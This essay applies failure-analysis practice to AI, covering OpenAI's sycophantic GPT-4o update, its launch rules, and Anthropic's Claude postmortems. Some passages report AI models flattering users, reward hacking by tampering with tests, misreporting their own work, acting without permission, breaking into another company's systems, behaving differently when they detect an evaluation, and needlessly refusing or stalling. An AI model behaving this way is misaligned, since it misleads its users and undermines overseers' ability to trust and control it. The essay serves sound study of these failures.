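# Engineering principles drawn from the study of AI failures

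## What it means to study failure in engineering, and what AI changes

Engineers study failure by examining a system that has gone wrong, working out why, repairing it, and turning what they found into instructions for the next design. In *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) call the systematic analysis of failures a core engineering principle and partly credit it for the low failure rates of aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure because those fields also have licensing, inspection and decades of experience. The practice is younger in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, outside investigators and academic researchers have begun to publish accounts of AI systems that misbehaved, some of which end in rules for design. Judging them requires a few terms, most of them borrowed from older fields.

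### From fault to harm

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, describes a problem with rental cars on ferries on the coast of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the cars on board. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

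A *fault* is a defect in a component, setting or procedure that can lead to a failure. Here, the fault was the device's rule, which treated any movement with the engine off as theft. A *failure* is an event in which a system does not do what its makers intended, or does something it must not do. In this case, the failure was that the cars would not drive off the ferry. The resulting harm was that passengers were stranded and the service stalled.

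*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, adds a step between fault and failure. This is the "error", a wrong state inside the system that may not yet have reached any user, such as the disabled car in the middle of the crossing. Many errors never reach a user. A fault can also lie dormant for a long time, as the anti-theft rule did on dry land. And the failure of one system can be a fault for the next, as the car's failure was for the ferry service.

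In Leveson and Thomas's example, no component of the car failed, and the device did exactly what its makers had specified. Avižienis and colleagues' definition of failure covers this case. Under their definition, a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Thomas (2013) adds, in slides for a course on the same method, that the conditions to consider are the worst ones. A deck full of cars that no driver can start causes delays on a calm day, but might lead to deaths in a fire. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a single rental car had failed to start a month earlier and the crew had pushed it ashore, that would have been a near miss. Near misses provide evidence without the harm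 of an accident, and aviation law treats the most serious ones accordingly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) defines a "serious incident" as one with a high probability of an accident, and generally requires an investigation, as it does for an accident.

### Why "the root cause" is often several causes

A *contributing cause* is one of several conditions without which the failure would have been less likely or less severe. In the ferry case, these included the device's rule, its use on cars hired out among islands, the drivers' habit of switching off their engines aboard, and the number of such cars on the water that day. If any one of them had been absent, the ferries would have kept running or lost less time.

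*How Complex Systems Fail*, by the physician Richard Cook, argues that hospitals, power grids and transport systems have many layers of defence, so an overt failure requires several flaws at once, each insufficient alone. Calling one of them the root cause is therefore, in his view, a social act of blame rather than a technical finding. John Allspaw, an engineer, applied this argument to software on his blog Kitchen Soap (2012). People keep looking for a single cause, he explained, because finding one lets them blame somebody for being careless and end an uncomfortable investigation.

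Cook and Allspaw hold that each cause is necessary. The weaker definition above, which requires only that a condition made the failure more likely or worse, fits AI better. A condition may raise the rate of a failure from one response in a thousand to one in twenty without being necessary for the failure in any particular response.

Investigators and engineers still disagree about how to use the word "cause". A 2008 meeting of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, recommended that accident reports list both immediate causes and deeper systemic ones. The international pilots' federation IFALPA argued in 2023 that reports should replace "causes" with "contributing factors", because calling a pilot's mistake a cause always implies blame. Usage also varies among software engineers. In a study of one company described in the magazine ACM Queue, developers spoke of the "root cause"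 twice as often as security engineers, who used the term twice as often as operations engineers. Singling out one cause can be useful, because an engineer with a week for repairs has to choose where to start, and an unranked list of twelve contributing causes doesn't help with that choice. But the choice only settles where to intervene, and the other eleven conditions remain after the repair.

### The learning loop

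A *postmortem* is a written account of a failure, its causes and the changes that follow. A *corrective action* is a change engineers make to stop a particular failure from recurring. Altering the anti-theft device would have been a corrective action, whereas towing the cars ashore was a repair. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, advises teams to decide in advance which events need a postmortem. Its examples include outages longer than a set limit, any data loss, and failures that the monitoring missed.

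The postmortem belongs to a longer procedure, which has six steps.

1. Record the failure. Somebody saves the logs, the settings, the software version and the input before they disappear.
2. Reconstruct the events. Investigators establish what happened in what order, and what the people involved knew at each moment. Cook calls hindsight the main obstacle here, since anyone who knows the outcome finds the warning signs plainer than they were.
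3. Explain the failure. Investigators name the contributing causes and the evidence for each. Good evidence is a reproduction: the failure returns when they restore the condition and goes when they remove it.
4. Correct the causes that the team can reach.
5. Test the correction. Engineers recreate the old conditions and check that the failure stays away, and that the change has not brought a new one. Cook warns that remedies usually make a system more complex, which gives later failures more places to start.
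6. Generalise. Engineers derive a *design rule*, an instruction for future designs that is specific enough to check. For the ferries the corrective action might be to remove the device from cars rented near the harbour. A design rule might tell engineers to list every ordinary way a vehicle can move with its engine off (ferry, tow truck, car transporter) before they let any device disable it.

Established practice covers the first four steps much better than the last two. Under the international rules, as IFALPA summarised them in 2026, the final report on an air accident contains facts, analysis, conclusions and recommendations. Whether a recommendation works becomes clear later, if at all. In software, according to ACM Queue, 91% of survey respondents saw recording fixes as the core purpose of their post-incident meetings. The most common postmortem template often serves to show that the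 organisation took action, without showing whether that action was completed or had any effect.

The sixth step matters most where failures repeat. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre, and all ten had met the same types of failure more than once. One blamed the habit of solving each scenario separately instead of looking for a generic solution. Ten people at one centre are a small sample, though five interviews at other organisations suggested the same. Cook thinks an identical accident is already extremely unlikely, because the mixture of flaws in a system keeps changing. The two claims probably concern different events. Everyday software failures recur, so fixing their causes has a direct benefit. A catastrophe that got past many defences is very unlikely to recur in the same form, so most of what engineers can learn from it is the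 general rule.

### Where the practice comes from

The best-known statement of the idea is in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) by Henry Petroski, a civil engineer at Duke University. He treated each design as a hypothesis, which a collapse refutes but years of standing never quite prove.

Accident investigation added institutions to the study of failure. Under European Union regulation, the sole objective of an air safety investigation is to prevent future accidents, "without apportioning blame or liability". The investigating authority must also be independent of the bodies that certify aircraft and control air traffic, so that nobody examines their own work. A company that writes a postmortem about its own product lacks this independence.

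Software operations adopted the rule about blame, which Google traces to healthcare and avionics. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy* explains how Allspaw applied the reasoning at Etsy, an online marketplace. Investigators need engineers to describe what they did, saw, expected and assumed. Engineers who fear punishment leave those details out, so nobody understands the failure and it happens again. Etsy (2016) later published a guide for people who lead postmortem meetings. Slides that an Etsy engineer showed at QCon London, a software conference, in 2014 list two of Petroski's books among their influences. The evidence that blameless postmortems reduce failures is weaker than their popularity suggests. Google is confident that it has fewer outages because of them, but its chapter gives no figures.

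### How this differs from a list of values

Much writing on responsible AI starts from values. *Responsible Engineering*, a textbook chapter from late 2023, collects several lists of them. Microsoft's six are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Google lists seven. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch had by then catalogued 173 sets of guidelines and found transparency, non-discrimination, accountability and safety in all of them.

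These lists state aims without explaining how systems come to miss them, and a reviewer cannot check a design against an aim like "be transparent." Engineers who study failure start instead with a particular event and the conditions behind it.

Studying failures still requires values, because somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. The same chapter describes how YouTube's recommendation system promoted conspiracy videos because they kept people watching. The system worked as measured by viewing time, and a team that logged only outages would have had nothing to investigate. Lists of values help people decide which events to record as failures, and studying those events shows how they come about.

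### The AI terms

A *model* here is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them step by step, using examples. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next fragment of a text. It then answers a user's question one fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities.

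Developers often train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model produces responses to a task, a *reward signal* scores each response, and training changes the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from human raters, from a second model that predicts what raters would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. *Reward hacking* means obtaining a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, if the score depends on passing tests, tampering with the tests can earn as high a score as writing a correct program.

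An *evaluation* is a set of test tasks with a scoring method, which developers run on a model or a whole system. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a command, and the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task ends.

Users always interact with a model as part of a larger system. The output also depends on the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the servers that run the model, the settings for random sampling, the filters and the agent's permissions. A fault in any of these can spoil the answers even when the model's parameters are unchanged.

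### What AI changes for the investigator

Ordinary software has a specification, at least in principle, and code that an engineer can read. *Responsible Engineering* points out that machine-learning components come from data, without specifications or guarantees. An investigator therefore often cannot test for a departure from the specification, one of the two kinds of failure that Avižienis and colleagues distinguish, and has to argue from what the system was for. The fault may lie in the training examples or the reward signal, far from where the failure appeared, and retraining to remove it can change other behaviour too. The investigator also cannot interview a model as Allspaw would interview an engineer, because a model's explanation of its own conduct is another output that needs checking against the logs.

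The software also draws each fragment at random, so the same input can give a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Engineers faced a similar problem before AI. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "elusive" when nobody can trigger it systematically, and they count most of the faults left in large, complex software as elusive. With a language model, however, even a complete record of the input may not be enough to reproduce the failure, which makes the fifth step of the loop much harder. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, a hundred runs will all be clean about 37% of the time even if the correction did nothing. It takes about three hundred clean runs to push that chance below 5%.

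Investigators of AI failures also have less time. Under the international rules that IFALPA summarises, a final accident report is due within twelve months if possible, which suits aircraft types that fly for decades. AI developers replace their models within months, so a report on that timetable may describe a system that nobody can run any more. *Responsible Engineering* therefore counts knowing which model version produced an output, and how the developers had trained it, among the basic tools. A rule that applies to only one version is no longer useful once that version is replaced, so turning corrective actions into design rules is more urgent than in aviation.

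Finally, a system can behave differently under test than in use. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator in Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. The simulator left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots kept braking, harder and longer than necessary. AI evaluations can mislead in the same way when their tasks lack some feature of real use. Unlike a pedal, a model can also respond to signs that its input comes from a test, such as an artificial task or an oddly empty file system. A clean result is then evidence about behaviour in evaluations, and the investigator still needs records from actual use.

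## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users (April 2025)

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. The update had done well in most pre-launch reviews, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users. AI researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with people or praising them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

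The main record of the case is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem dated 2 May. In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage and preferred it to the company's first statement, which he had found "relatively thin". But OpenAI was investigating its own product, so the public has only the company's account of what happened in training and review.

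### From rollout to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. For two days OpenAI's staff watched early usage, internal signals and comments from users, and by Sunday they could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly softened the behaviour but did not change the trained model. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because a sudden switch could have caused new problems in the service.

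OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which could pose risks to mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's shorter statement from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even rare bad replies would have reached many people. Neither statement includes a count of the conversations affected or of any harm that followed.

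OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for that part of the document.

### How several good changes could make a bad one

To build an update like this, OpenAI's engineers train an existing model on examples of ideal responses and then apply reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals the engineers choose and how much weight they give each one.

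The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes to memory (ChatGPT's use of a person's earlier conversations). One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable reply. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

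As an invented example, suppose a user shares a weak business plan and the model can reply candidly or flatter the user. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while the flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the total reward is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, the candid reply gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66.

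| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 | Candid |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.64 | Candid |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattering |

The flattering reply outscores the candid one when the primary weight falls below 0.625. Suppose the weight starts at 0.70 and two teams each propose a change that lowers it by 0.05. Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, so both pass their separate tests. Together they lower the weight to 0.60, and the flattering reply wins by 0.02. Over many rounds of training, even that small advantage can make the model flatter users habitually.

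The example is relevant because OpenAI tests adjustments separately before combining them, but it is a simplification. The company has not published its weights, and memory and fresher data would not affect the model in the same way as a simple change of weight. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. The flattering reply in the example is also a mild case of reward hacking, which researchers have produced deliberately in experiments.

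### What the reviews could and could not show

Every candidate model went through four kinds of review before launch. One was A/B testing, in which the company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

| Review | What it measured | Result in April 2025 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared tasks: maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | No launch evaluation measured sycophancy |
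| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talked with the model and judged how it felt | Some testers worried about tone and style, and some found the behaviour slightly "off" | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no result against launch | Most tests of deception and false statements tracked progress and could not block a launch |
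| Small user trials | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model | Approval does not show whether a reply was good for the user |

The user trials had a weakness that more participants would not have cured. They measured approval partly through the same buttons that fed the new reward signal. A model that has learned to collect thumbs-up should do well in a trial that counts them, whether it learned to be more useful or more flattering. Ten times as many users would have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. (Evaluations can also measure the right quantity and still be too weak to detect a small decline, as happened at another company.)

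The safety evaluations had a different blind spot. They mostly tested how the model responds to people who want to misuse it. In April, the users themselves were at risk, and they had asked for nothing improper.

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching mirroring (a model's imitation of the user) and emotional reliance. None of that work had become part of the launch process.

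### The decision to launch

The update had scored well and pleased trial users, but some of OpenAI's testers had a vague complaint about it. OpenAI launched it because of the trial users' reactions, and within a week said that this was "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake in the affair was that OpenAI had trusted its metrics over its testers.

That judgement is probably right, though it is easier to make in hindsight. If the testers had also found most of GPT-4o's earlier updates slightly off, and those updates had done no damage, their warning was weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI has not published how often testers raised such concerns. The testers were also partly worried about a change in tone and style rather than flattery.

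The better argument against launching is that holding the update back for a week would only have delayed some modest improvements, while releasing it exposed hundreds of millions of people to whatever the testers had noticed. When launching could do so much more harm than waiting, even an unreliable warning deserves some attention. OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching and withholding, but it could also have asked the testers what exactly felt off and written a few dozen prompts to measure it.

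### How much OpenAI established

OpenAI said the version restored by the rollback gave more balanced responses, which places the fault somewhere in the update but does not show which part was responsible. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its 2 May postmortem, it widened the explanation to a combination of changes, each of which "may have played a part", and called this an early assessment.

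Establishing the cause more firmly would take an experiment. Engineers could retrain the model without the thumbs signal, keep everything else the same, and check whether the flattery disappears. They could then do the same for memory and for the newer data. These three changes make eight possible combinations, which a large company could probably test, although a typical update also contains many smaller adjustments. OpenAI reports no such experiment. When it discussed the incident again in August 2025, it mentioned the prompt change and the rollback but added nothing about the cause.

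The rules about review rest on better evidence than any rule about how to mix reward signals, because OpenAI could find the review failures in its own records. It had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and managers launched the update even though some testers had expressed unease. These facts hold even if the thumbs signal turns out to have been harmless.

### The rules OpenAI drew

OpenAI promised these changes on 2 May:

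- Problems of behaviour can block a launch. Made-up facts, deception, unreliability and personality all count. The company commits to stopping a release on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials look good.
- Sycophancy evaluations become part of the launch process.
- Spot checks and interactive testing carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers in an "alpha" test.
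- Offline evaluations and user trials improve, and cover more of the Model Spec.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

Of OpenAI's commitments, blocking launches over behaviour matters most, because it shifts the burden of proof to those who want to launch. Previously, a test for malicious misuse could stop a release, while evidence of deception or a strange personality was mostly weighed against other considerations. But OpenAI didn't say how bad the behaviour must be to block a launch. The commitments to add sycophancy evaluations and announce updates are specific enough to count as design rules, but giving testers "more weight" is closer to a principle, since no reviewer could say when the company had complied.

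In its earlier statement, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in feedback and to let users choose among several default personalities. Letting users choose may please more people, but any of the personalities could still flatter them.

### Sycophancy tests after the incident

The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI's public report on the safety tests of its next major model, compares GPT-5's sycophancy with GPT-4o's. On a fixed set of messages chosen to resemble real traffic and to tempt a model into flattery, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common from the fast model than from GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI called the trial figures preliminary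 and gave only the relative change, so the remaining rate is unknown.

The figures suggest a real improvement and show that OpenAI had begun to measure the behaviour it had missed. They do not test the explanation for the April update's flattery, because GPT-5 was a different model with different training. OpenAI had also made the sycophancy score a reward signal, which in the invented example amounts to subtracting a penalty from each reply's reward. If the flattering reply has a sycophancy score of 0.6 and the candid one 0.1, a penalty weight of 0.1 reduces their rewards to 0.60 and 0.63, so the candid reply again has the higher reward.

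A penalty for flattery only works on what the grader recognises as flattery. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release by the blogger thezvi, argues that such training could teach a model to flatter without the user noticing, which would be more dangerous in the long run. It also concedes that forcing the crude flattery of early 2025 to become subtler was a large improvement. The worry is reasonable, but no measurement here confirms it. Testing it would take a grader not used in training, or people who judge the advice without knowing what the user hoped to hear. After using the model, thezvi wrote that its sycophancy "still isn't great", but this is one person's impression.

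When GPT-5 replaced the older models in ChatGPT's menu, some users protested that it was stiff and robotic and that GPT-4o had been more personable, according to the data company Surge AI. A thumbs-up does not show whether a user liked a response for its warmth or its flattery, so user approval can still favor flattery.

OpenAI had also studied emotional reliance without testing for it at launch. On 3 October 2025, the company released an update that was meant to help ChatGPT respond to people in distress. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and claimed to have reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers the update, added a set of test conversations on emotional reliance to OpenAI's published evaluations. It appeared on 27 October, more than three weeks after the update went live.

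By April 2026, OpenAI's tests were closer to ordinary use. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 wrote a new final reply to recent conversations with the previous model, with identifying details removed. OpenAI then used automatic labelling to check for deception and other problems. Simulated users also held long conversations with the model about mental health and emotional reliance. Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 before release, which resembles the promised alpha test, though the partners were not volunteers from the public. OpenAI warned that the replayed conversations can give biased estimates. It said the method had been able to predict very significant increases in bad behaviour, but a launch decision may require detecting smaller ones.

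Sycophancy has since become harder to track. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has headings for deception, errors that users flagged and outside alignment tests, but none for sycophancy in its sections on model safety, health and alignment. One would expect a check on a well-known past failure to have a heading. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally or under another name, but readers cannot tell from the headings whether the 2025 improvement lasted.

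There is clearer evidence that OpenAI has acted on its promise to treat no launch as small. Its system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) covers an incremental update and includes tests for deception and mental health conversations. By contrast, OpenAI did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update in April 2025, because it expected the change to be subtle.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

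The best public test of the launch-blocking rule came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in internal alignment tests, which check how well a model does what people want, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

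Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a lazy model that stops at every obstacle and one that always finds a way around but may exceed its authority. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the model, and Ray (2026) reported the decision in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* on the eve of the company's developer conference.

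OpenAI kept a more capable model unreleased because of deception, which fits the May 2025 rule that listed deception as a blocking concern. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution by then. Its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, it had paused training on its most capable models (GPT-6.1 Astra was not among them), and it was publicly calling for slower development. The reports do not connect the decision to the GPT-4o incident, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule or these later concerns led to it.

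The case also doesn't test the harder part of the promise, which is to block a launch when testers are uneasy but the measurements are good, as they were in April 2025. In September 2026 the measurements were bad, so blocking the launch did not show that the company would act on testers' unease alone.

A decline in behaviour does not always block a release. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than its predecessor in some ways and less in others when it was released, though OpenAI suspected that false alarms explained part of one increase. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. According to the new system card, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is close to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely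 to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The decline may well have been smaller this time, but outsiders cannot compare the two without the scores for GPT-6.1.

The reliability of a launch rule based on tests also depends on the reliability of those tests. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment evaluation in 14% of samples. Apollo, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that the model behaved better under test than in use. Within individual test settings, though, it found no consistent link between this awareness and deception. The quoted GPT-6.2 card reports that GPT-6.2 showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In a September 2026 revision of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures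 does not establish reliability across settings.

Outsiders can therefore check whether OpenAI publishes notes for an update, which behaviours it reports on, and whether a release that was announced or known to journalists fails to appear. They cannot see the threshold for blocking a launch, how much the testers' opinions count, what weight the thumbs signal now has, or how many candidates the company has quietly dropped. OpenAI could make the rule much easier to check by publishing, before testing begins, the scores that would stop a launch, and then recording each case in which managers overruled a tester's objection and why.

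## Two periods when Claude's answers got worse (2025 and 2026)

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has twice published a postmortem after weeks of complaints that Claude had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, covers a decline in August and early September. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, covers a decline in March and April. Because the same company wrote both, they offer a rare chance to check whether the lessons of one failure helped with the next. Anthropic was investigating itself both times, as OpenAI was when it wrote about its flattering GPT-4o update.

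In neither case did Anthropic trace the problem to the trained models. The faults lay in the software between the models and their users.

### Three faults in the servers, August 2025

The first fault was in routing. On 5 August, some requests to a model called Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, conversations of up to a million tokens (fragments of text). Short requests got worse answers there. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic over the servers, which unintentionally misrouted many more requests. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in this period had at least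 one message misrouted.

The second fault corrupted the output. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Engineers found the problem and undid the change on 2 September.

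The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It had existed for some time, but a workaround had hidden it.

### How a workaround hid the compiler fault

Claude's software discards improbable tokens before it draws the next one at random. It ranks tokens by probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping when their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. Claude is too large for one chip, so this ranking requires many chips to exchange data.

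In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature, a setting for randomness, was zero. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable token. The engineers added a workaround for that case.

In August 2025, engineers traced the symptom to numerical precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler could convert some operations to 32 bits, which keep more digits. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4009. In the 16-bit format both round to about 0.4004, so the tokens are tied in a 16-bit operation, while the first ranks higher in a 32-bit operation. When this kind of mismatch gave different results for the highest-ranked token, that token could drop out altogether.

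On 26 August (25 August elsewhere in the postmortem), Anthropic deployed code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers believed they had solved the root cause, so they removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had also hidden for eight months. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. With certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, it returned completely wrong results.

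The fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. It also undid the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, because users' reports fitted the fault, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although nobody could reproduce the problem on that model. The engineers then replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

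The engineers followed much of good practice when they went back to an old workaround, explained the symptom and corrected a real cause. But they wrongly assumed that the symptom had only one cause. While a workaround is in place, nobody can see what else it suppresses, so removing it deserves as much testing as adding a new feature.

A suitable rule would be to run the system without the workaround, in every configuration in use, and compare its results with an exact calculation before release. This would have taken fairly little effort, because nobody has to judge answer quality. Given the same probabilities, the approximate and exact methods should pick the same top token, so a clear mismatch reveals a fault. Anthropic's engineers later built a small program of this kind for the compiler's developers. It gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU. But Anthropic's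 published list of changes contains no rule about removing workarounds.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Changes to the harness in Claude Code and related products caused the second decline. The harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and record of the conversation.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort" from high to medium. This setting influences how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort it sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users could choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off and reversed it on 7 April.

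The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save users money. Anthropic's servers cache the processed form of a recent conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. This copy expired after an hour without activity, and the servers then had to process the whole conversation again, so Anthropic decided to delete the model's older reasoning once at that point. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn of the session. Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

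Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to reveal this bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One, a change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. As in 2025, unrelated software hid a fault from the people looking for it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

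Anthropic called long-idle sessions a "corner case". Willison (2026) replied on his blog that he had eleven such sessions open and probably spent more time in them than in fresh ones. His habits may be unusual, but anyone who leaves an agent overnight and returns to it in the morning is also using a long-idle session. Engineers would miss this case if they based their test plan on how they imagine a session.

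The third change was an instruction in the system prompt, released on 16 April with Opus 4.7. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

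That result is weaker than it looks because Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or evaluations. If engineers run twenty independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of at least one. A drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Withdrawing the line was still sensible because doing so had little downside.

### Why several causes looked like random variation

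Each change affected different people at different times.

| Change | Main period | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Sonnet 4 users whose conversations reached the wrong servers |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Some users of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault | 26 August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5 users, possibly some on Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
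| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | People who returned to a session after an hour |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code users on three models |

In late March 2026, a programmer who had chosen high effort and started a new session for every task would have noticed nothing. A colleague who kept the default effort and returned to yesterday's session would have had two problems. On 12 April both would have had normal service, and a few days later both would have been affected by the length limit. If the company receives their complaints together, without the settings and session histories, the complaints contradict each other. Anthropic gave this explanation for both periods, and said each time that early reports were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user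 feedback.

Some users tried to find the cause themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from reading several files before an edit towards editing straight away. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that after early March, her script caught Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission about ten times a day, up from zero before.

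Laurenzo linked the decline to a feature that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that she was probably misreading part of the data, because the feature changed only what users could see. Her date in early March matches the change in default effort described in the postmortem, so she probably detected a real decline but misidentified its cause. Timing can easily mislead when several changes are made within weeks of each other.

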